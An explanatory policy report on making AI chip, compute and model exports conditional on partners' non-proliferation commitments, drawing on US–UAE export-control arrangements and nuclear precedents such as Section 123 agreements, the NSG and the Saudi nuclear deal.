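# Conditioning AI technology transfer on non-proliferation commitments by partner countries

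## What is transferred, and what is promised in return

In conditional technology transfer, a government allows a sensitive technology to be exported only if the recipient commits to keeping it secure, using it for agreed purposes, and not passing it to others. Nuclear suppliers have worked this way for decades, normally requiring a state to sign such commitments before it receives a reactor or fuel. The United States now applies the same idea to artificial intelligence (AI), covering the chips that train and run AI models, the computing power of those chips, and the models themselves. The supplier country is the state whose law controls the export, and the partner country is the state that receives the technology or whose companies do.

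The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) made such a bargain in May 2025, when they announced a framework for cooperation on AI. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* described it as resting on "a set of joint commitments" to protect the technology. The United States would help to launch a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster. In return, according to a White House statement quoted in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to the American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of US technology, and to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

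On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports of most commercial goods, delivered much of the American side of the deal. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows UAE government agencies and a short list of companies to receive advanced AI chips without a licence for each shipment. Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the companies include the Emirati AI firm G42, its affiliate Core42, and American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Every other company in the UAE still needs a licence.

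BIS cited the UAE's "commitment to implementing effective export controls" and military partnership as reasons for the upgrade, and the partnership may have weighed more. According to the Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, the UAE had flown dozens of airstrikes against Iran in the preceding months, and its officials lobbied the White House for the new status after the war began. The case is therefore poor evidence of what technology promises can secure by themselves, but it does show why a supplier might want them. Freifeld noted that the UAE is the only country in its new export-control group that belongs to none of the multilateral regimes, in which supplier states agree on common lists of sensitive goods. The other members have obligations under those regimes, and the UAE's bilateral promise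 has to substitute for such obligations.

### Three meanings of non-proliferation

A non-proliferation commitment for AI can mean any of three promises, and a partner can keep one while breaking another.

The most familiar promise is not to retransfer the technology, which means not passing it, or access to it, to another country, company or person. Retransfer includes shipping chips over a border, copying a model onto someone else's servers, and letting an unapproved customer use the chips over a network. Export officials call it "diversion" when an item ends up with somebody other than the approved user, and the UAE's promises are mostly about preventing this. Diversion was also the main worry about G42. Officials in Washington had argued over its licences partly because it might serve Chinese customers.

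A promise about restricted capability concerns what the partner itself builds. The partner might agree not to train models above a certain size, or not to develop a model with some specified dangerous ability, much as a nuclear partner might agree not to enrich uranium. It could keep every chip under guard inside its own borders and still break this promise. A Carnegie Endowment survey of American views, written in late 2024, includes the argument for asking for such a promise: if the United States exports large clusters of chips and advanced models, more countries may join the race to build the most capable systems, and each additional racer leaves everyone less room for testing and precaution. But partners often want the chips in order to build such systems. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) reports that Saudi officials, for example, describe the first Nvidia chips planned for the state-owned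 company HUMAIN as a sovereign asset for training national models. Such a partner would lose some customers by promising not to pass chips on, but it might have to give up the whole project if it promised not to train large models.

The remaining promise is not to use the technology to help anyone obtain nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It has to cover both the partner's own laboratories and a single customer asking a chatbot questions. Existing law covers some of this through "catch-all" controls, which Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes as applying even to software and technology that are on no control list if they are destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the systems that deliver them. These controls do not cover cyber weapons, so an agreement that includes them needs its own definition.

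An agreement that simply forbids "proliferation" does not settle whether a partner may train a model on imported chips and then publish it for anyone to download. The chips themselves have not moved, so whether the partner has broken a promise on retransfer depends on whether the agreement mentions models made with them. Whether it has broken a promise on capability depends on how strong the model is, and whether it has helped a weapons maker depends on who downloads it.

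### How export controls work

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules for commercial goods, software and technology with possible military uses. They cover export from the United States, re-export from one foreign country to another, and transfer within a foreign country. US jurisdiction continues after an item leaves the country, so the owner of a server that has been in Abu Dhabi for two years may still need US permission to sell it to a neighbour. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national can also count as a "deemed" export, even if nothing crosses a border.

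A licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction, and BIS can attach conditions to it. A licence exception is a standing permission for anyone who meets its terms. One exception, for certain restricted software and technology, requires the exporter to first obtain a written assurance covering, among other things, the re-export of products made directly from that software or technology. This assurance is a useful precedent for AI because it covers products made with the export as well as the export itself.

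Export controls depend on both the end user, meaning whoever will use the item, and the end use, meaning what they will do with it. Under BIS's UAE rule, chips can be exported without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that being on the list does not override the separate rules on forbidden end uses. A chip bound for an approved company but meant for a nuclear weapons programme would still need a licence.

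Control lists identify goods by technical description, which works well for chips and badly for models. As SIPRI explains, the lists can cover an AI model either as "software" or as "technology", meaning the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. Unless a list names it, software is controlled when its maker has "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled item, and technology is controlled when it is "required" for that item to reach its controlled performance. A model trained to guide a particular missile could meet either test, but a general-purpose model that can discuss missiles among many other subjects will usually meet neither, however capable it is.

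In January 2025, the United States added model weights, the numbers learned in training, to its export control list. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run the model. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the next administration declined to enforce. BIS formally removed the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). American controls on models now depend on end-use rules and orders to individual companies. A supplier that wants a partner to protect weights will therefore have to include that duty in their agreement.

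For chips the key measure is total processing performance (TPP). The control list computes it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add operations that the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and bit length is the size of the numbers it works on. The factor of 2 is there because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. The chip's rating is the highest value over all the bit lengths it supports. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 990 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 2 × 990 × 8, or a little under 16,000.

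Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of a group of chips. The November 2026 rule introduced a licence requirement for chips in data centres that serve companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, with a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast chips are, not how long they run or what they compute. A customer with 700 H100s for a week has the same aggregate TPP as one with 700 H100s for a year, though the second could train a far larger model. TPP therefore works reasonably well for promises about who gets access to chips, but poorly for promises about capability, which the total number of operations in a training run would measure better.

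### Five forms of transfer

A partner can receive AI technology as chips, rented computing power, access to a model that someone else runs, a copy of a model's weights, or weights that a developer has published. Enforcement depends on whether the supplier can take the technology back, see what happens to it, and stop the partner or anyone else from copying it.

Chips shipped abroad are hard to take back, and the host government could even seize a whole data centre, as the Carnegie Endowment survey points out. The supplier can still refuse the next shipment, which is a real threat while each generation of chips is much better than the last. Because chips are physical objects, inspectors can count them and a buyer cannot simply duplicate them. However, inspectors cannot easily learn from a count what the chips have been computing, or for whom.

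When a customer rents computing power, the hardware stays with the data centre's operator and the customer uses it over a network. The operator can end the service in minutes, but the customer keeps whatever it has already trained. The operator knows who pays and how much capacity they use, but may not know what they are running. The law has been the weak point, because BIS used to advise that providing computing power was outside the EAR if the provider shipped nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November 2026 rule closes part of this gap by treating a switch to a prohibited use as a transfer of the chips, which needs authorisation. WilmerHale questions whether BIS clearly has statutory authority for the whole rule, since the agency had earlier backed a bill to grant such a power and Congress did not pass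 it.

Hosted access gives the supplier the most control. The partner sends questions to a model and gets answers, while the provider keeps the weights. The provider can log traffic, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. It can also shut off access entirely, as happened in June 2026, when BIS ordered the American developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not reliably screen users by nationality, so it switched both off for everyone, according to Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026). Hosted access does not rule out distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the first one's answers to copy its abilities. It is also unclear how export rules apply to hosted access. Hoefer asks whether the export is the weights, the act of answering or the capability itself, and American regulators have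 not published a general answer.

Weights placed in a partner's data centre are close to the opposite case, because anyone who obtains the file can copy it perfectly, and a supplier that demands its return has no simple way to know that no copy remains. How serious this is depends on who runs the machines. Under a 2024 partnership, Microsoft operates its own cloud inside G42's data centres, and Chavez reports that Microsoft has considered a "vault-within-a-vault" design to isolate chips and weights both physically and in software. If that works, the arrangement is more like hosted access than a handover. But the data centres are still on Emirati soil, and the Carnegie Endowment survey notes that physical access makes it easier for a host state to steal weights.

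Openly published weights cannot be traded for non-proliferation commitments. Export controls generally exempt software and information in the public domain, and there is no particular recipient to ask for a promise. Open weights also weaken bargains over everything else, because a partner that can download something nearly as good for free has little reason to accept conditions on a closed model.

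| Form of transfer | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Can the supplier see how the partner uses it? | Can the supplier prevent copying? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips shipped abroad | No, but it can stop further shipments | Location, through inspections; computation, only with the operator's records or special monitoring | Yes in practice, since chips are very hard to manufacture; resale and renting out remain possible |
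| Rented computing power | Yes, if the operator cooperates or answers to the supplier's law | Customer and volume; often not the task | Nothing to copy in the hardware, but the customer keeps any model it trains |
| Hosted access | Yes, at once | Yes, through the provider's logs | The weights, yes; distillation only in part |
| Weights in a partner's data centre | Not reliably | Only if the supplier's own company runs the system, or the partner reports | Only as well as the security of the site allows |
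| Openly published weights | No | No | No |

A supplier can enforce a promise only if it can detect a breach and still has something to withhold. The table shows where both conditions hold. A promise not to retransfer chips is reasonably enforceable, because a missing rack can be noticed and the partner will want more chips next year. A promise not to use those chips for weapons work is much harder to enforce, because a forbidden simulation looks like any other workload from outside. With hosted access, the provider can refuse weapons questions itself and hardly needs the partner's promise for that, but the partner can investigate and prosecute users whom the provider can only ban. With model weights, a single breach may be permanent. The supplier cannot take the weights back, so it has to penalize the breach by withholding something else, such as the next model, the next shipment of chips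 or some unrelated part of the relationship.

The two sides also want opposite rows of the table. A supplier would like to offer hosted access that it can cut off. A partner that saw Anthropic's models become unavailable in June 2026 because of a foreign government's order has good reason to want chips in its own buildings, and perhaps model weights too. The Gulf deals are mostly compromises between these positions. Chavez calls the result hybrid sovereignty, in which the host country pays for and owns much of the infrastructure, while in many cases American firms keep control of the cloud software and the models.

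### Who can be bound

A supplier country can put obligations on the exporter, the operator or the partner state. People often confuse these, partly because the documents have misleading names. Despite its name, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement behind the Microsoft–G42 partnership is a contract between the two companies, which their governments helped to shape.

The exporter is the easiest party to reach, since it is usually an American company with American assets and staff. BIS uses it to put pressure on others. Under the November 2026 rule, an exporter should keep records of the foreign data centre's know-your-customer checks, which cover who its customers are and who owns them (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If the data centre will not give enough information, the exporter has to resolve that warning sign before it ships.

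The operator can come under obligation through the chips themselves or through conditions it accepts in order to get them. The November 2026 rule applies to whoever possesses the chips, even a foreign operator that took no part in importing them. When the US government approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips each for G42 and HUMAIN, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals depend on the two companies meeting security and reporting requirements. For the Microsoft–G42 contract, Chavez lists financial penalties, arbitration in London, and a joint compliance committee that is supposed to meet every quarter. These concrete remedies are in some ways firmer than anything in the public framework between the two governments. But the contract appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates, not G42's other projects or any other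 company in the country.

A government assurance, a formal promise from one state to another about an export, can close several of these gaps. The most important gap concerns the partner government itself. G42 can promise not to give weights to a foreign intelligence service, but it cannot credibly promise to refuse its own government, which can compel it, infiltrate it or take it over. Only the state can promise not to do these things. The Carnegie Endowment survey cites the Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and took sensitive information, and it compares the possible seizure of a data centre to Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal.

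The state can also bind people who never signed anything. It can make diversion a crime, search cargo at its ports and require every data centre on its territory, including those that buy chips second-hand, to check its customers. It can also let in foreign officials. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, but an American official has no police powers there. An end-use check, an inspection after delivery to confirm that the item is where it should be, depends on the host government's consent. Even if an operator invites inspectors to its site, the government can refuse them visas.

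A state's promise can also outlast a company. Operators change owners, go bankrupt or move their headquarters, and G42 plans to become an American company. Its approval and Core42's lapse on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives further notice, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. The two companies have to become American by then or apply again, and the rule does not define what becoming American involves. The UAE government's commitments would still apply to whoever ended up with the chips.

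A government assurance can still be weak. Courts are unlikely to award damages for breach of a vaguely worded framework, and a supplier that needs the partner's airbases may choose to ignore a breach. The UAE arrangement has this weakness. BIS cites the country's commitment as a reason for the better treatment, but the expiry date it set for G42 and Core42 depends on the two companies' nationality, not on whether the government keeps that commitment. BIS could still reverse the country's status quickly by issuing another rule, since it issued this one without advance notice or public comment.

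The approved list also covers UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. When a ministry receives the chips, the state is both the end user and the party making the promise. It has no commercial licence to lose or contract with Microsoft to breach. Apart from the general end-use rules, the supplier can rely only on the government's assurance and whatever checks the government has agreed to allow.

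## The conditions attached to nuclear exports

The basic terms of nuclear trade come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Under Articles III and IV, these other members in effect accept inspections in exchange for access to nuclear trade.

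Article III requires each member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It also bars suppliers from exporting nuclear material, or equipment designed to process, use or produce it, to such a state unless the material concerned is under safeguards. In return, Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

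Article IV does not oblige any supplier to sell a particular item, and it does not list which technologies count as peaceful. The difficult cases are enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium, and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. Both can produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb, and the treaty bans neither. Saudi Arabia, for example, may legally enrich uranium under IAEA safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). A supplier that wants a partner to give up these technologies has to seek that commitment separately, usually in an agreement between the two governments.

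### India's 1974 test

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States agreed to sell the heavy water that the reactor needed to run on natural uranium. India promised both countries that it would use what it received for peaceful purposes. Neither contract defined "peaceful purposes", and neither provided for international inspections, since the IAEA did not exist until the following year.

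A reactor like CIRUS makes plutonium that is well suited to weapons. India built its own plant at Trombay to separate that plutonium from the used fuel, and no agreement gave Canada or the United States a say in this. On 18 May 1974, India set off a device containing plutonium from CIRUS in the Rajasthan desert and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

The claim was more plausible then than it sounds now. The United States had spent years studying how to dig harbours and release natural gas with nuclear explosives, and Article V of the NPT promises members the benefits of peaceful explosions. But American officials had already warned India in 1970, and Canadian officials in 1971, that they would treat any nuclear explosion as a breach. India did not accept that reading, and the wording of the original contracts did not settle the dispute.

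Canada froze nuclear cooperation within days of the test and ended it in 1976. The United States kept shipping fuel to Tarapur, an American-built power station, for several years. But the test changed the terms suppliers set for exports. Seven of them, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common rules, and the group that grew out of those meetings published guidelines in 1978. That year Congress also passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which rewrote the conditions for American nuclear exports.

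### The nine conditions of Section 123

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement with the partner's government before almost any significant civil nuclear trade can begin, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2024) explains. People in the field call these "123 agreements". In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Squassoni (2018) traced their nine requirements to the 1978 Act:

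1. The partner guarantees that safeguards will stay on everything supplied for as long as it holds the items, even if the agreement itself ends.
2. A partner without nuclear weapons must have IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those with no American content. Suppliers call this full-scope safeguards.
3. The partner promises not to use the transfers, or material made with them, in any nuclear explosive device, in research on one, or for any other military purpose.
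4. If the partner tests a nuclear device, or abrogates its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, the United States may demand the return of its exports and of the nuclear material made with them.
5. The partner needs American consent before it retransfers nuclear material, equipment or classified data.
6. The partner must give the material adequate physical protection against theft and sabotage.
7. The partner needs American consent before it enriches or reprocesses the material, or otherwise alters its form or content.
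8. The United States must approve in advance where the partner stores plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials closest to use in a bomb.
9. If the partner uses sensitive American technology to build a plant or produce material of its own, the other conditions apply to the result.

Several of these conditions address specific weaknesses in the CIRUS contracts. The third names explosive devices, so nobody can argue that a peaceful explosion counts as a peaceful use. The seventh would have let the United States veto the separation of the plutonium at Trombay. The first would have put inspectors at the reactor, and the fourth would at least have given the suppliers an agreed response to the test.

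The U.S. Code's *Cooperation with other nations* describes the first condition as "a guaranty by the cooperating party", meaning the partner government, not the utility that buys the reactor.

The conditions also apply to material that never came from the United States. If a partner buys an American reactor and runs it on uranium from Kazakhstan, it needs American consent to reprocess the used fuel, because the plutonium in that fuel was made in American equipment. Material from different suppliers mixes, so governments track the obligations on paper. If a third of the uranium going into a plant carries obligations to the United States, a third of what comes out does too. This accounting works because a partner can weigh and record nuclear material at each step.

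The ninth condition covers copies of American nuclear technology. Without it, a country that received the design of an American enrichment plant could build a second one from local parts and claim that it had imported nothing. The condition applies only to plants and material made with "sensitive nuclear technology", which is a narrower category than nuclear know-how, and applying it requires showing that the second plant used the first one's technology.

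The right of return is probably the weakest of the nine conditions in practice. A power reactor that has run for ten years is too large and radioactive to ship back. The right still gives the supplier an agreed legal ground for stopping fuel and spare parts, and it is more useful for fresh fuel or separated plutonium, which can be shipped.

A supplier can give consent in advance instead of case by case. The Arms Control Association notes that the United States gave Japan advance consent to reprocess used fuel for its civil power programme. The U.S. agreement with South Korea allows enrichment below 20 percent if a joint high-level commission approves. Later decisions of this kind are "subsequent arrangements", which under the U.S. Code also include contracts to supply nuclear material and equipment. If an arrangement requires a proliferation assessment, officials must judge whether the safeguards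 and the partner's peaceful-use promises are adequate for it. A supplier can therefore enter an agreement that lasts for decades and still leave the most sensitive decisions for later.

The president may exempt an agreement from any of the nine conditions after finding that including it would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or defence. An exempt agreement takes effect only if Congress votes for it. An agreement that meets all nine goes to Congress for 90 days of continuous session and then takes effect unless both chambers vote against it. Since the president can veto their resolution, opponents usually need two-thirds of each chamber to block the agreement. Leaving out one of the nine conditions is therefore much harder politically than leaving out a condition the statute does not require.

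Congress also wanted the new terms in existing agreements. The U.S. Code's *Renegotiation of agreements for cooperation* required the president to start renegotiating every agreement that was in force on 10 March 1978. India was again the difficult case. It had bought the Tarapur nuclear station under a 1963 agreement that promised American fuel. It kept the reactors but refused to accept full-scope safeguards as a new condition. The United States stopped supplying fuel after 1980, and in 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply it instead.

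### The Additional Protocol

Full-scope safeguards can miss undeclared sites, because under the standard agreement inspectors go mainly to places where a state has declared nuclear material. Iraq was an NPT member with such an agreement, yet in the 1980s it ran a secret weapons programme, partly in undeclared buildings. After that programme was discovered in 1991, and after a similar crisis over North Korea, the IAEA's members drew up the Additional Protocol, completing it in 1997.

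A state that adopts the protocol must report more, including fuel-related research and relevant imports. Inspectors can visit sites that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as a centrifuge workshop, and can ask to see undeclared locations to resolve a question. They can also take environmental samples over a wide area. The Arms Control Association counts 144 states with the protocol in force, plus Euratom, the European nuclear body.

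The protocol is not among the nine conditions, but according to Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, the United States has required it of partners since the presidency of George W. Bush. She finds only two current partners without it, Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other through a regional arrangement. In 2019 Congress put the practice into law. The president may not send Congress the proliferation assessment for a new agreement unless the partner has implemented the protocol, or unless he first reports that the deal serves American security and does not contribute to proliferation.

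### Know-how and Part 810

An engineer can help a foreign nuclear programme without shipping anything, by sending drawings or giving advice. The US Energy Department controls this kind of help through a federal regulation called Part 810, which applies to American companies and individuals. It covers training, consulting and technical data in any form, including computer files. It also covers "deemed exports", which means sharing technology with foreign employees in the United States.

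A general authorization covers ordinary work on power reactors in countries on an approved list, most of which have 123 agreements, and the company mainly has to file reports. A company needs a specific authorization to work in other countries, or to help with enrichment or reprocessing anywhere. The Secretary of Energy can grant one only with the State Department's agreement and after finding that the activity is not "inimical" to American interests.

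The department normally also asks the recipient's government for an assurance that it will use the know-how only for peaceful purposes and will not pass it on without American consent. Part 810 therefore combines a duty on the exporter with a promise by a state. It is the closest nuclear precedent for controlling technology that people can copy, such as software.

The assurance is harder to verify than anything in a 123 agreement. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium, but they cannot count the copies of a reactor manual, and a supplier cannot take back what a foreign engineer has learned. Enforcement falls mostly on people within reach of American courts. In 2017 the nuclear engineer Allen Ho pleaded guilty to recruiting American specialists without authorization to help the state-owned company China General Nuclear Power, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison. The regulation exempts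 public information, as other export controls do, and fundamental research.

The United States can authorize technology sharing under Part 810 before a partner country accepts the broader conditions of Section 123. From late 2017, the first Trump administration issued seven authorizations for companies to share nuclear know-how with Saudi Arabia, years before the kingdom had accepted those conditions. The companies were competing for reactor contracts and wanted to discuss their designs. The disclosures were probably modest.

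### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

American conditions lose much of their force if another country will sell without them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which grew out of the London meetings and now has 48 members, sets common minimum terms in its guidelines. Each member government applies these guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export law. Members can change them only by consensus.

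The 1978 guidelines asked recipient governments for a formal assurance that they would not use the exports for any nuclear explosive. They also required safeguards and physical protection for listed items, and the same assurances from any third country that later received them. For enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants, members also asked for safeguards on any plant of the same type that the recipient built within an agreed period. This is firmer than the ninth condition of Section 123, because the supplier does not have to prove that the new plant copied the exported one.

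Until 1992, most suppliers required safeguards only on what they exported. A state outside the NPT could buy an inspected reactor, run uninspected ones next to it, and move its scarce engineers between them. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, the NSG made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. Members exempted contracts they had already signed, and some interpreted the exemption broadly. Russia relied on a 1988 deal to build reactors in India, and China claimed that an old agreement with Pakistan covered two more reactors there, though other members doubted this.

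The terms are stricter for enrichment and reprocessing technology. Under the guidelines in force since 2011, suppliers should export it only to a state that has full-scope safeguards and either the Additional Protocol or, until it has the protocol, suitable arrangements with the IAEA, such as a regional inspection system. Suppliers should also prefer "black box" plants, which the recipient can operate without learning how to make the machines inside.

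### Three agreements compared

The UAE, India and Saudi Arabia each negotiated with the United States under the same statute, but with very different results.

| | UAE (2009) | India (2008) | Saudi Arabia (signed July 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | The UAE gives up both on its territory | India keeps its own plants and may reprocess American-origin fuel in a dedicated plant under safeguards | The kingdom does not give them up; enrichment is possible by written agreement after a joint study |
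| Inspection | Full-scope safeguards and the Additional Protocol | Safeguards on facilities that India lists as civil, with a limited protocol | Full-scope safeguards, with extra inspections only at sites of cooperation with the United States |
| Role of Congress | Agreement takes effect unless Congress blocks it | Agreement needed a vote in favour | Agreement takes effect unless Congress blocks it |
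| Main concession to the partner | Equal treatment with its neighbours | Access to nuclear trade while it keeps its weapons | A possible route to enrichment |

The UAE's agreement became known as the "gold standard" because the country made a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Menton counts only two of 26 agreements that meet the standard, those with the UAE and Taiwan. The UAE probably gave up little that it wanted, because it had no enrichment plant and a 2008 government policy paper had already ruled one out to reassure other countries about its plans.

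The UAE's negotiators did, however, protect it against a neighbour getting a better deal. The agreement requires the UAE's terms to be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those the United States gives any other state in the Middle East, according to a Congressional Research Service report cited in Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE is not automatically freed from its own, but it is entitled to learn what the neighbour obtained and to ask for an amendment. The clause also makes every later concession in the region harder for the United States to make, because it may have to offer the UAE the same.

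India, by contrast, had never joined the NPT, had tested weapons again in 1998, and would not accept safeguards on its military plants, so it could not meet the second condition of Section 123. Congress allowed an exemption in the Hyde Act of 2006, and in September 2008 the NSG agreed to let its members trade with India. Congress approved the US-India agreement in October.

In return, India separated its civil from its military facilities, put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, and closed the CIRUS reactor in 2010. It also agreed to continue its moratorium on testing, to sign an Additional Protocol, and not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. But the other eight power reactors stayed outside inspection, and imported fuel for the civil reactors left more of India's own scarce uranium for military use. The United States also agreed to help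 India build a fuel reserve against supply interruptions, which weakened the most practical penalty for a future test.

The agreement with India brought little commercial return. The Bush administration had argued that American firms would sell reactors, but the Arms Control Association points out that none has done so since 2008. Supporters valued the agreement more for the strategic relationship with India, and it did better by that measure. As a precedent for export conditions, it showed that a large enough partner could refuse full-scope safeguards for three decades and then obtain an exception to the rule that its own nuclear test had helped prompt.

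### Saudi Arabia in late 2026

The talks with Saudi Arabia lasted more than a decade, largely because the kingdom would not accept the terms the UAE had accepted. Energy Secretary Chris Wright and his Saudi counterpart signed an agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026 (Davenport 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). It was still not in force at the start of December. The administration had sent it to Congress on 24 August, but the 90-day review period began only when the Senate returned in September, and it ends in mid-December.

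Two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, were preparing to force a vote against the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement. According to Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), they conceded that they would probably fail because the House had no time to vote before the deadline. If Congress does not block the agreement, the two governments must still exchange diplomatic letters to bring it into force. President Trump has said he will not complete it until Saudi Arabia joins the Abraham Accords and recognizes Israel, a condition that is not in the text. The Democrats also won both chambers in the November elections, and the new Congress could make the agreement difficult to carry out, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

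The agreement leaves the decision on enrichment for later. The two countries will first spend two years on a joint study. After that, material covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing", initially to no more than 5 percent uranium-235, the range for ordinary reactor fuel. The limit could rise to 20 percent after a second study. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent, but most of the work needed to reach that level is already done by 20 percent.

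Menton stresses that the text does not oblige the United States to supply any enrichment technology. Every 123 agreement contains an American veto, but this one is unusual because it describes in advance how the United States might give its consent, to a country that does not yet have a power reactor. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons, even as a black box.

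Officials have suggested that an American company could run an enrichment plant and keep Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, found no such terms in the agreement, though they may be in two side letters that the administration has classified. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the two-year study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another supplier after ten years. If that is right, the United States would have a veto over American material but could only delay the programme as a whole. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* had earlier proposed a moratorium of perhaps ten years with continuing review, which would also have postponed the question, but for longer than the study does.

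The inspection terms are a more serious departure from past practice. In place of the Additional Protocol, Saudi Arabia accepts a bilateral safeguards agreement that the IAEA will carry out. Inspectors can visit a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, but the agreement covers only sites involved in cooperation with the United States. A uranium mine or workshop that Saudi Arabia built by itself might not be covered. If a visit does not settle a question, the agreement provides for consultation, not access elsewhere. The arrangement is therefore reasonable for detecting diversion from American-supplied plants but poor for finding a secret plant somewhere else.

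Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, considers the deal's inspection provisions satisfactory, according to WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an Associated Press report. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argues that the deal keeps China and Russia from building the Saudi programme. Other suppliers have historically asked for fewer assurances. But the Arms Control Association notes that neither China nor Russia has ever given Saudi Arabia enrichment technology, although both already cooperate with it. Russia prefers to sell fuel for the life of its reactors. The threat that a rival will supply the technology therefore looks weaker for enrichment than for reactors.

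The gap in inspections matters more because of Saudi Arabia's intentions. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". American intelligence agencies believe the country has not ruled out a weapons programme, according to a Washington Post report cited in Ynetnews' *US intelligence warns Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons*. Saudi Arabia also lacks comprehensive export-control laws, according to the administration's own proliferation assessment, so its government would be promising to prevent retransfers by its companies without yet having full legal power to stop them.

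The UAE can now invoke its equal-treatment clause. While Saudi enrichment is only a possibility, it may be debatable whether the Saudi terms count as better under that clause, but the lack of an Additional Protocol makes them different from the first day.

### Statistical studies of nuclear assistance

Political scientists have tested whether civil nuclear trade spreads weapons by comparing countries over time. A typical dataset records whether each country started a weapons programme or acquired a bomb in each year, and the researchers adjust for factors such as wealth, industrial capacity, rivalries and alliances. Only ten countries have ever built a nuclear weapon, and perhaps twice as many have seriously tried, so judging a few cases differently can change a result.

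In *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states with more of this cooperation were more likely to begin a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced military threats. In the simplest comparison, a state with at least one agreement was several times as likely to start a programme as a state with none. But the baseline probability was very low. If a state's chance of starting a programme is 1 in 1,000 a year, a fivefold increase makes it 1 in 200, so the great majority of recipients still never try.

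Fuhrmann argues that civil help trains scientists and builds facilities, which lowers the cost of a bomb and makes it more tempting in a crisis. He found the relationship even for help that suppliers usually consider harmless, such as training and research reactors. India fits this explanation well. But a state that already wants a bomb may seek civil help as a cover, in which case the ambition comes before the agreement. Adjusting for known threats reduces this problem but does not remove it, because researchers cannot observe a government's private intentions.

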